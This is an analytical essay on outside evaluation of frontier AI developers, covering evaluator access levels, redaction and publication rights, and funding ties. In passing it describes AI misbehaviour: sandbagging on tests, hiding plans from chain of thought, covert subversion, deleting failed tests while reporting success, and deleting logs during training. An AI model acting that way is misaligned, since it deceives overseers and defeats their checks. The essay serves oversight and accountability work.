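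METR was also critical in November, after comparing the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in the company's AI development, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration but did not prevent the criticism. This study was separate from the work of the six embedded staff.

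These cases are good evidence that a voluntary evaluator can publish unwelcome conclusions, but weaker evidence about the system as a whole, because both involve METR, a determined evaluator, and Anthropic, a company that had publicly staked its reputation on outside scrutiny. Published reviews also don't show what happened at companies that refused to take part or left. Even at Anthropic, METR had to assume that many answers were given in good faith when it reviewed the company's 2025 pilot report on sabotage, and it warned that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

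A reader commented beneath METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true in early 2026, but it became less true in September, when Amodei and Altman publicly promised outside evaluation and their companies signed the White House Accord. Anthropic would now find it hard to expel METR without explaining why. But the accord commits companies to work with independent evaluators in general, so a developer could replace a demanding team with a more accommodating one and still claim to be keeping its commitment.

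Consent that a developer can withdraw at will supports accountability only to the extent that withdrawal is visible and has consequences for the developer. A contract could ensure both, without any new law, by setting a minimum term, requiring the developer to announce and explain an early ending, and letting the team publish whatever it had found by then. Amodei described the planned access as "permanent" in September, but Reuters, Clubic and Infobae did not report how long METR's agreement lasts or how either side could end it. If Anthropic can end it at short notice and keep unpublished findings confidential afterwards, it can suppress a report even without the right to veto publication.

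## How much can an outside team see and do?

By January 2026 evaluators were regularly testing models before release, but they usually had days rather than weeks and knew little about how the developer had made the model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed a vocabulary for these restrictions that separates access to the model, information about the model, and time. They wanted to clarify what counts as "appropriate" access, which the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks signatories to provide but doesn't define.

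### Model, information and time

With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model requests and reads its answers. Even with black-box access, the developer may also supply earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version and the chain of thought, and may let the evaluator switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the inside. For instance, the evaluator might see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, or fine-tune the model on its own examples. With white-box access, the evaluator can read and alter the numbers passing through the network and train the model toward any objective it chooses. The developer can grant white-box access while keeping the model on its own servers.

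The relevant information includes the training data, the instructions and tools the model will have in use, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. A developer may only confirm a fact, as OpenAI once did when it told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, or it could hand over complete test reports and transcripts.

The Code of Practice suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. In 2025, Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo found low rates of deception but was concerned that the model might have recognised that it was being tested.

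Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access, including checkpoints, a helpful-only version, chain of thought and control of the filters | Grey-box access, including fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses | White-box access, including internal activity, custom training objectives and the filters themselves |
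| Information | Topics in the training data, the model's instructions and tools, statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work | Detailed test methods and the settings used to run the model | Full internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data, the design of the software that runs agents |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
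| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

They read the Code as requiring at least AL1, so the week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have been too short to qualify. They thought AL2 was "clearly within reach" for developers. Outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model, so the case for AL3 rests on experiments with models whose weights are public.

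### How a dangerous ability goes unnoticed

Suppose a new model can break into a practice copy of a company's network in 30 of every 100 attempts, as long as it runs inside a program that lets it keep notes and retry failed commands. An evaluator wants to know whether the model has this ability.

If the developer supplies only the version it plans to sell, the model refuses every time. The evaluator learns that the safeguards work against a plain request, but not what an attacker could do after bypassing them. A helpful-only version would remove this obstacle.

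The evaluator then runs the helpful-only version inside a simpler program of its own, where the model succeeds in 1% of attempts. The chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.99^50, or about 60%, in which case the evaluator may report that the model lacks the ability. The developer could prevent this mistake with one sentence saying that the developer's staff had reached 30% with a better program.

Once it knows this, the evaluator has to build a similar program, fix its faults and repeat the tests. If that takes 12 working days and the evaluator has five, it can only pass on the developer's figure unchecked. With 20 days, it could reproduce the result and might find that the developer had also set the model up badly and that the true figure was higher.

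A model could still defeat all these efforts by recognising the test and failing on purpose. The evaluator might respond by fine-tuning the model on solved exercises, which can bring out hidden abilities, or by searching its internal activity for signs of sandbagging. Both methods need grey-box or white-box access.

More of one kind of access only partly makes up for a lack of another. A team that can see word probabilities can get a reliable result from fewer attempts, which saves time. But a team with only a week can't make much use of a thousand pages of internal results, and even a complete description of the training data may not reveal a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. More time can also help the developer, because evaluators can rerun a test that made the model look more dangerous than it is. A long evaluation, though, delays the release or leaves the evaluator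 with results for a version the developer has since changed.

The taxonomy works well for testing what a model can do, but it has no separate category for interviewing employees or reading internal messages. Both become important when an outside team is judging whether training has gone wrong or whether a company's own checks are any good. OpenAI's new assessors are supposed to answer such questions.

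### What Apollo, METR and Transluce may examine at OpenAI

The agreements that OpenAI announced in November 2026 cover three assessments with quite different scopes, plus work by Goodfire that is closer to technical help. The terms below come from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors, partly as Mowshowitz quoted them.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and would OpenAI's safeguards detect it? | How did the model misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did existing tests and monitors miss? | How good and how complete are OpenAI's own alignment tests? |
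| Team | Six people | Not specified | Not specified |
| Duration | Four months | Not specified | Six weeks from early December |
| Models | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | Relevant checkpoints from the one run | A handful, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Data | Relevant training data, test results, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Records of the model's attempts during training and testing, and misalignment monitoring records | Selected alignment tests, many transcripts from past training and test runs, safety case documents |
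| Staff contact | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Not specified | Researchers OpenAI has approved |

Apollo has the broadest question of the three. It will assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert human control, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models did not attempt it while OpenAI was using them internally, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. The table shows Apollo's access for the first stage of this work. Apollo plans one report on the incentives in training and another on the remaining claims.

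The claim about detectability seems to matter more than its place at the end of the list suggests. If a model could plan subversion without leaving traces in its written reasoning, a clean record of internal use would be much weaker evidence that it had never tried. Apollo will have to establish how far it can trust the records before it can conclude much from finding no signs of subversion in them.

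METR's assessment examines one selected training run in depth. METR sets its own priorities and can repeatedly search the records, analyse what it finds and conduct experiments to draw out bad behaviour, but it cannot use this assessment to follow a problem into a different run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two sides agreeing its scope, though both intend it to be broader than the October exercise, in which outsiders found weaknesses in that monitoring.

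Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the tests that OpenAI runs in post-training, the stage at which a developer turns a model that predicts text into a usable assistant. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists deception, manipulation and "reward hacking" (getting a high score in training without doing the intended task) as examples of what those tests should catch. If OpenAI had 20 tests for lying in conversation and none for lying about completed work, a model could pass all of them and still mislead users. Transluce can run some of its own tests and tools on the available models, so it should be able to check for such gaps rather than only read about OpenAI's methods.

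Six weeks is a short time for this, and an early December start puts Christmas and New Year in the middle of it. But Transluce can ask for more access during that time, and it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. The terms of METR's 2026 pilot with four developers did not guarantee that readers would learn of a refusal. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a follow-on assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions, but they have not finalised the details.

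The arrangements are mixed by the standards of Charnock and colleagues. Four months is several times the minimum in the Code of Practice, and raw chains of thought and training records are far more than ordinary testers see. But Mother Jones reported that OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risk or intellectual property protection. The intellectual property exception could cover a lot of training data, which is the main evidence for Apollo's first claim.

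### Is this the access Altman promised?

In a statement dated three days before OpenAI's announcement, Transluce said the access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The critics who made the same point about the whole programme had therefore read the terms correctly.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. Apollo can talk freely only with people on an approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read Slack, OpenAI's internal chat system.

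An approved list of interviewees is tolerable if an assessor wants an engineer to explain a dataset, since OpenAI presumably knows who built it, but it works badly if an employee thinks the dataset is misleading and wants to tell an outsider quietly. Access to Slack would be useful because employees didn't write the messages for an assessor. An engineer might complain there that a monitor had been failing for weeks, and the complaint might never reach a formal document.

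Mowshowitz added that none of the assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had listed that job first when he proposed embedded evaluators, and Altman had replied that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo's work on internal use may partly address it, but finding that no model attempted subversion would not show whether the company kept its commitments.

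The three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed that autumn also thought the company was retreating from Altman's commitment, and argued that the structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Mikita Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week there. Altman had already made a public promise, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The three have a personal dispute with OpenAI, but they had also worked closely with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and knew how such access operated in practice. Mowshowitz worried that their dismissal would make the remaining staff more cautious with outsiders, regardless of what the written rules allow.

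OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, told NPR that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, those most important for assessing "key, relevant and timely safety claims". Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

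Ahmad's argument has some merit. A new employee with a laptop and a Slack account might learn less about a training run in four months than a team that receives the checkpoints, the data and the records of every intervention. Targeted access may be better than general access for answering a question that OpenAI and the assessor have both identified as important, but it is a poor way to find out that they have picked the wrong question.

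The absence of standards is a weaker defence, because Anthropic also lacked them in October, when it began giving six METR staff employee-like access, the highest of its three tiers. OpenAI could have said it needed time to reach that level, or that it had changed its mind about whether the idea was wise. Nathan Calvin, another critic whom Mowshowitz quoted, called METR's part of the programme "extremely narrow" but accepted the collaborations as a reasonable first step. That seems right for now. The planned follow-on with Transluce is the earliest concrete test of whether OpenAI means to go further.

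### What METR had asked for

METR had described much broader access in October 2026. For independent experiments on unreleased models, it wanted access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted by Mother Jones. This would include the training code and the company's simulation tools. METR also proposed an alignment assessment that would survey misalignment broadly and try to establish the worst outcomes a developer's agents could plausibly cause. It also asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example.

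OpenAI let METR examine one training run, and acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. It chose the largest run, which is a sensible place to look for problems that grow with the amount of training. But a survey is meant to find out where to look more closely, and OpenAI decided that before METR arrived.

The difference in tools could matter as much as the difference in breadth. Suppose METR finds a transcript in which an agent deleted a log file during training. With the transcript and a checkpoint, METR can read what happened and question the model. If it also had the training code and the simulated computer the agent was using, it could rerun the episode a hundred times, changing one detail at a time, to see whether the agent deleted the log because it was short of disk space or because the log recorded a mistake. The agreement allows experiments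 on checkpoints, so METR may be able to answer part of that question. OpenAI also says that assessors may receive source code where their work needs it, but it did not list source code among the materials for METR's assessment.

Apollo will now cover some of what METR wanted to, by looking at internal use and at behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. Dividing the work means that a mistake by one team won't spoil all of it, but the teams could miss a pattern that starts in a training run and continues into internal use, because each would have only half of the evidence.

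### What deep access revealed at Anthropic

None of the November assessments at OpenAI had produced a report by early December 2026. The best evidence of what such access can achieve comes from METR's study, published on 5 November, of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, nearly three times the 20 working days in the Code of Practice. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces the study's summary in German. The summary lists figures on the stages of training and the computing power used for each, test scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of the acceleration, forecasts for future models, and interviews with staff.

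METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. METR based this partly on a combined index of benchmark scores, which had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

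The unreleased models made a visible difference here. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR saw three recent ones under code names, the last of which finished training in September or October, during the study. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in the underlying pace. The internal models made that argument untenable. They changed the estimate much less, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model to 1.9, which is well within the uncertainty.

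The internal data probably helped more to explain the acceleration than to measure it. An outsider who sees models improving faster can't easily tell whether the company has found better methods or just bought more chips. METR had the figures for computing power and was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. According to interviews, researchers mostly used the models as assistants, and fully autonomous contributions were still a small part.

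Access to staff also gave METR the results of informal Slack polls, in which employees reported being around 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and one person's speed does not carry over to a whole company. If Anthropic had published the polls by themselves, readers would have had no measured rate of progress to compare them with.

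The result surprised METR's team, which, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected substantial acceleration. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carried a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that reviewers with more access form a clearer picture. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers of the report got a less clear picture than METR did.

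*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a lighter review, done for METR the same autumn, of a different part of Anthropic's August report. The reviewers relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Reviewers who work this way can find a gap in an argument or a conclusion that doesn't follow, but they can't discover that a figure is wrong or that an inconvenient test result was left out.

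After 11 weeks, METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following year. But it said it had no confidence in that conclusion, because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. A team that left after two weeks might have reported one of the earlier views, unaware that further work would soon have changed its mind.

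## Who decides what gets published?

METR read far more at Anthropic than it could publish. Most outside teams also see more than they can publish, because a developer that shows them confidential material usually keeps some power over the report. The developer may be able to comment on a draft, redact parts of it, delay it or refuse to approve it.

### Comment, redact, delay, approve

Suppose an evaluator gives a new model 400 programming tasks. In 12 of them, the model deletes a failed test and reports success. The evaluator sends the developer a draft of its findings.

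A developer that can only comment on a report might point out that in five of the 12 cases, the instructions had told the model to delete old tests. The evaluator would then correct the figure from 12 to seven, making the published report more accurate. The developer might also suggest a gentler summary. The evaluator can refuse, but may be reluctant to if it hopes to be invited back.

Reviewers' comments can also change the developer's own report. A draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR's final review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. The revised report was better, but readers never saw the earlier draft. METR (2026) left a clearer record for the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, by publishing separate reviews of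 the version dated 11 February and the revision it received on 3 March.

If the developer in the example had the power to redact, it could remove the figure of seven in 400. If the evaluator is not allowed to say that something was removed, readers might assume that it never measured the rate.

A developer can make a report less useful by delaying it, even if the text doesn't change. A month's delay is sensible if the report describes a security hole that the developer needs time to close. But if the report comes out six months after the model does, customers will have chosen the model without knowing about the finding, and the developer may already have replaced the model. If the right to delay has no time limit, the developer can use it to block publication indefinitely.

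A developer with the power of approval can stop publication. It may rarely need to, since an evaluator that needs approval will probably write something the developer can accept. Anthropic had a broadly similar right over METR's 2025 review, which it checked before publication under a non-disclosure agreement and did not change. METR had an informal understanding that the check was meant to catch leaks of confidential information, not to approve its conclusions, but such an understanding depends on the developer's continued goodwill.

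A developer with broad power to redact a report may in effect decide whether it gets published. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If "confidential" covers everything the evaluator learns through non-public access, including its own results on an unreleased model, the evaluator needs consent to publish almost all of its report.

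### OpenAI's final say over system cards

OpenAI described its publication terms for outside evaluators in a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Evaluators who independently tested a released model could publish without approval. Results from pre-release testing fell under a non-disclosure agreement. Evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish them and had to accept review and possible redaction of any details from that period.

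Many readers see outside findings only in a model's system card. OpenAI said it printed excerpts that it and the evaluator had agreed on or written together, and that it had "the final say for what content goes in System Cards". Sometimes it wrote its own summary and showed it to the evaluator before release. Because the developer chooses what to include, a system card can quote an evaluator accurately and still mislead. For example, if a model lied in 2% of ordinary tasks and 15% of tasks with a tight deadline, the card could report only the first figure.

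The survey also covered xAI and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer. Unlike OpenAI, Zhipu selected a commitment to reproduce an independently written report in the model card without redactions. But it also selected arrangements that allowed redaction and would not name its testers, so outsiders can't check which terms applied to which testers. OpenAI's terms were restrictive, but it was specific about them. xAI said it had commissioned no independent testing for dangerous capabilities before releasing the model in question.

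### What changed between 5 and 8 October 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised evaluators more freedom to publish, Anthropic by renouncing "editorial control" and OpenAI by endorsing "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on. Reuters reported no similar change at OpenAI.

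Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had told familiar evaluators that they controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models worked and built a relationship with the company. A week later it set out the same distinction in its three tiers of access.

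OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Neither reply contradicts what the sources said. Anthropic denied only that the description fitted "all" its discussions, and a company can give up the right to approve a full text and still control its most important paragraphs. OpenAI's account of its standard practice also did not match the terms of that summer's exercise with METR and Redwood Research on its internal monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those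 redactions. They had agreed to these terms but said they expected more transparency in future.

Rumman Chowdhury, a US science envoy for AI under President Biden, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. The White House Accord calls for independent evaluation but does not specify who should control the findings. In September, evaluators tried to address this with a public letter setting out minimum conditions, including independent control of findings. More than 200 researchers had signed it by the time of the Reuters report.

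### Apollo's terms and what employees say

The agreement between Apollo Research and OpenAI, announced in November, gives the evaluator more freedom than OpenAI described in the 2025 survey. Apollo's two reports will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. In the announcement quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo said that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. OpenAI accepted a similar limit on what it withholds from Apollo, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

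The rule about unfavourable findings requires OpenAI to give another reason for a cut. It will often have one, because most unfavourable findings about an unreleased model involve confidential details. Suppose Apollo found that a particular reward in training had taught a model to hide its mistakes. OpenAI couldn't cut the finding because it was embarrassing, but it could ask Apollo to leave out the description of the reward as a trade secret. Apollo could still publish the conclusion and tell readers that it had left out strong evidence. Because OpenAI's motives are hard to prove, Apollo's right to explain an omission probably protects readers better than the rule about unfavourable findings.

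Apollo has stricter terms for anything it learns in conversation. It can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless it establishes that information independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal confirmation that it is true. OpenAI told NPR that there is a process for getting attestations.

If an engineer told Apollo's staff that a monitor was off for nine days, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and, if it found one, report it based on those records. If the records were unclear, Apollo would ask OpenAI for an attestation. Apollo could publish the fact if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

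This rule is reasonable because engineers misremember and speculate, and a casual remark is not a company's considered account of what happened. But Apollo also reveals what it has heard when it asks OpenAI for an attestation. If Apollo has spoken to only a few approved people about monitoring, managers may be able to guess the source, and an employee who expects this may keep quiet.

It is also unclear how much Apollo could say about a refusal. If Apollo wrote only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a fact about its monitoring, readers would worry without learning what the fact was. Naming the fact, for example that a monitor was off for nine days, would reveal the claim that Apollo was not allowed to publish.

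In its 2025 review of Anthropic, METR wrote down the assumptions its assessment depended on and asked the company to formally confirm each one. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It conducted only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

The written questions had more effect. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can train a model to leave harmful plans out of its written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR published its list of assumptions but could not publish Anthropic's responses.

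### Transluce and the models nobody outside can use

Mowshowitz reported that Transluce will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found serious deception in such a model that OpenAI's own tests had missed, it could tell OpenAI but could not publish the result.

OpenAI has an ordinary commercial reason for the restriction, since results for an unannounced model would show competitors what it was about to sell. But the public also has an interest in these models, because they can be dangerous before release. Letting Transluce publish once a model went on sale would protect the commercial secret with less harm to the public interest. For models that OpenAI never released, the agreement would need to set a fixed date for publication.

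### How METR judges a redaction

Developers also redact their own risk reports. Anthropic has let METR read the full text of some of these and comment publicly on what it removed. METR applies four criteria, which it first used in October 2025:

- Scope: the general nature and extent of the redactions.
- Justification: whether METR agrees with the developer's public reasons for them.
- Balance: whether they strike a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
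- Materiality: whether they bear on any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, assessed Anthropic's reasons for redacting five passages. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of these was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic gave "public safety" as the reason for the fifth, and METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security".

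METR thought that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have harmed Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also thought that Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little harm to itself. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions. METR's assessment meant that readers no longer had to wonder whether the redactions hid the worst news.

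In 2025 METR's comments also changed what Anthropic published. Anthropic had removed information about how it ruled out dramatic differences in ability between certain models, and METR recommended that it summarise what was missing. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had shared an estimate of how much more "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better methods) it had used to train Claude Opus 4, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed. It did not reveal the estimate or the details. These were the only redactions material to METR's assessment. METR agreed that they should stay secret, although it could not verify the estimate directly.

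The redaction criteria cover only what a developer wrote down and then removed, so a developer can avoid a visible redaction by leaving a fact out from the start. For the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions, and METR did not assess whether the risk report should have included the information in those answers.

### When the secret is the evidence

The five passages in the Opus 4.6 report were an easy case because METR's conclusions barely depended on them. METR's November study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models was a much harder case because its findings depended significantly on material that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings relied significantly on the missing material.

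In the German text reproduced by uncutnews.ch, METR lists important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but says some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. METR concluded that the public had to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal for such important questions. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't check one of the conclusions METR was least confident in.

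Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what was accelerating Anthropic's AI development would be commercially sensitive and risk giving others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

That is a serious argument, because the same fact can be evidence of a danger and show people how to increase it. Suppose Anthropic had found a training method that needed only a quarter of the computing power. Publishing a description of the method would help every competitor. If Anthropic published only the figure, the public would learn how large the gain was, and competitors would get much less help, though they would learn that there was something worth looking for. Developers could often reduce this conflict by publishing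 the size of an effect but not its cause.

This would not always be enough. To judge whether progress will keep accelerating, readers need to know whether the gain came from a trick that works once or from a process that AI systems can repeat, but the answer might reveal the method. Anthropic's commercial and safety interests also favoured the same redactions while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so an outsider can't tell which interest led to a particular cut.

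### Notice, a confidential copy or an arbiter

Public notice of a redaction is the easiest remedy, and METR already uses it. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face break-in, states at the start that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. A good notice also gives the reason for the cut and how much the conclusions depend on the missing material. Every agreement could require such notice, since a developer can nearly always disclose a redaction without revealing what it removed. But notice alone doesn't let anyone test the evidence. METR gave extensive notice in its November study, and readers still had to trust METR's interpretation.

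A confidential version for government would give the full evidence to people who might be able to act on it. Officials could compare several companies, which competitors can't safely do for themselves. However, the public would then have to trust the officials too, and a government that wanted its national companies to win might prefer to keep a worrying report quiet. Sharing the companies' secrets with officials would also make a leak more likely. The arrangement would be more useful if officials had to publish their own conclusion, even a short one.

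A second evaluator with access to the same unredacted material could do part of this job. If two teams read Anthropic's evidence and reached very different estimates of the acceleration, the public would learn how much the estimates depended on interpretation without seeing the confidential material.

A neutral arbiter could settle disputes over individual redactions. At present METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction by Anthropic, but it can't restore the passage. An arbiter could read the passage, apply something like METR's tests of balance and materiality, and order its publication. The arbiter would need technical knowledge and no stake in the outcome. It would also need a short deadline, because a finding about one model loses much of its value when the next model appears.

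The main difficulty with letting an arbiter settle disputes over publication is that a developer that lost a few rulings could respond by showing evaluators less. An arbiter would therefore work best where a law or long-term contract guaranteed the evaluator's access as well as its right to publish.

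## Who pays, and what makes a team independent?

An evaluator that is free to publish may still soften a report if it would lose money or access by being frank. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described evaluators as facing an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. Such conflicts can arise from several kinds of ties, however, and a rule that removes one may leave the others.

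### The ties that can bias an evaluator

Even if no one lies, a team's tie to a developer may tip close calls in the developer's favour, such as whether to class a flaw as significant or minor.

Fees are the most obvious tie, because an evaluator that gets half its income from one developer can't easily afford to lose the contract. Free computing is also a form of payment, because developers charge for their models by the token (a fragment of text often shorter than a word) and a long series of tests can use an enormous number of tokens.

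An evaluator's other business can affect its independence more than the evaluation fee does. A consulting firm might earn $5 million from evaluating a model and $100 million from installing it for clients, who may cancel if the model does badly in the evaluation. Ownership can also bias a report in either direction. A developer that owns part of its own evaluator would prefer a mild report, but a developer that owns part of a rival's evaluator might profit from a harsh report on the rival.

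Former employees of a developer may still have friends there or own shares in it, and evaluators who hope to work there have a reason to be agreeable. A donor may own part of a developer. Donors may also give money because they think AI is dangerous, so the evaluator may feel some pressure to find danger.

The hope of being invited back affects even a team with none of these ties, because developers decide who sees their unreleased models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

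### Anthropic pays Accenture

Anthropic announced Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Neither sum is the price of a contract.

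Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. It said that no settled system for funding independent evaluation existed yet, and that the work was too urgent to wait for one. In the long term, it said, "funding should come from pooled or government sources". The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traced this preference to a policy framework Anthropic had proposed in June.

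The two companies already had other business together. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a consulting practice built around Claude, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on the model. According to Stanciuc, Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture sells clients help with using Claude, so a report that damaged Claude's reputation would probably hurt part of Accenture's business.

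Accenture doesn't depend on Anthropic alone. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the Anthropic one. Accenture therefore has less to lose from offending Anthropic, but it also has a commercial interest in Anthropic's main competitor.

Anthropic openly acknowledged the weakness of paying its own evaluator, but the funding it would prefer would not solve the larger problem, because Accenture would still sell services built on Claude even if a government paid the full cost of evaluation.

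### METR relies on donors

METR says it accepts no funding from the AI companies it evaluates or from their employees. In August 2026 it announced $71 million in new commitments over six months. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) lists the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts among its funders. Organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into studying the risks of AI, also fund it. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubled the $71 million to get an annual rate of $142 million, but the commitments may cover several years. Donations can evidently pay for evaluation on a large scale, at least while public alarm lasts.

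METR does accept free compute. It says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens, which it uses for "evaluations, research, and engineering". *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* also mentions compute credits from its earlier work with companies.

Free tokens for testing a company's own model seem harmless, because they only give the evaluator access to the model it is testing. Free tokens for METR's other research and engineering are closer to a gift, since METR would otherwise have to buy them. METR could address most of this financial tie by paying for the tokens it uses in that other work, or at least by publishing their value.

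It is less clear who pays for the work at OpenAI. In October, CNBC described the funding of evaluators as an unanswered question, and OpenAI was still finalising its contracts. METR's policy rules out a fee from OpenAI, but in early December 2026 it was still unclear whether OpenAI was paying Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire. The answer matters most for Goodfire, which is also helping OpenAI improve its models.

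### The argument over METR's donors

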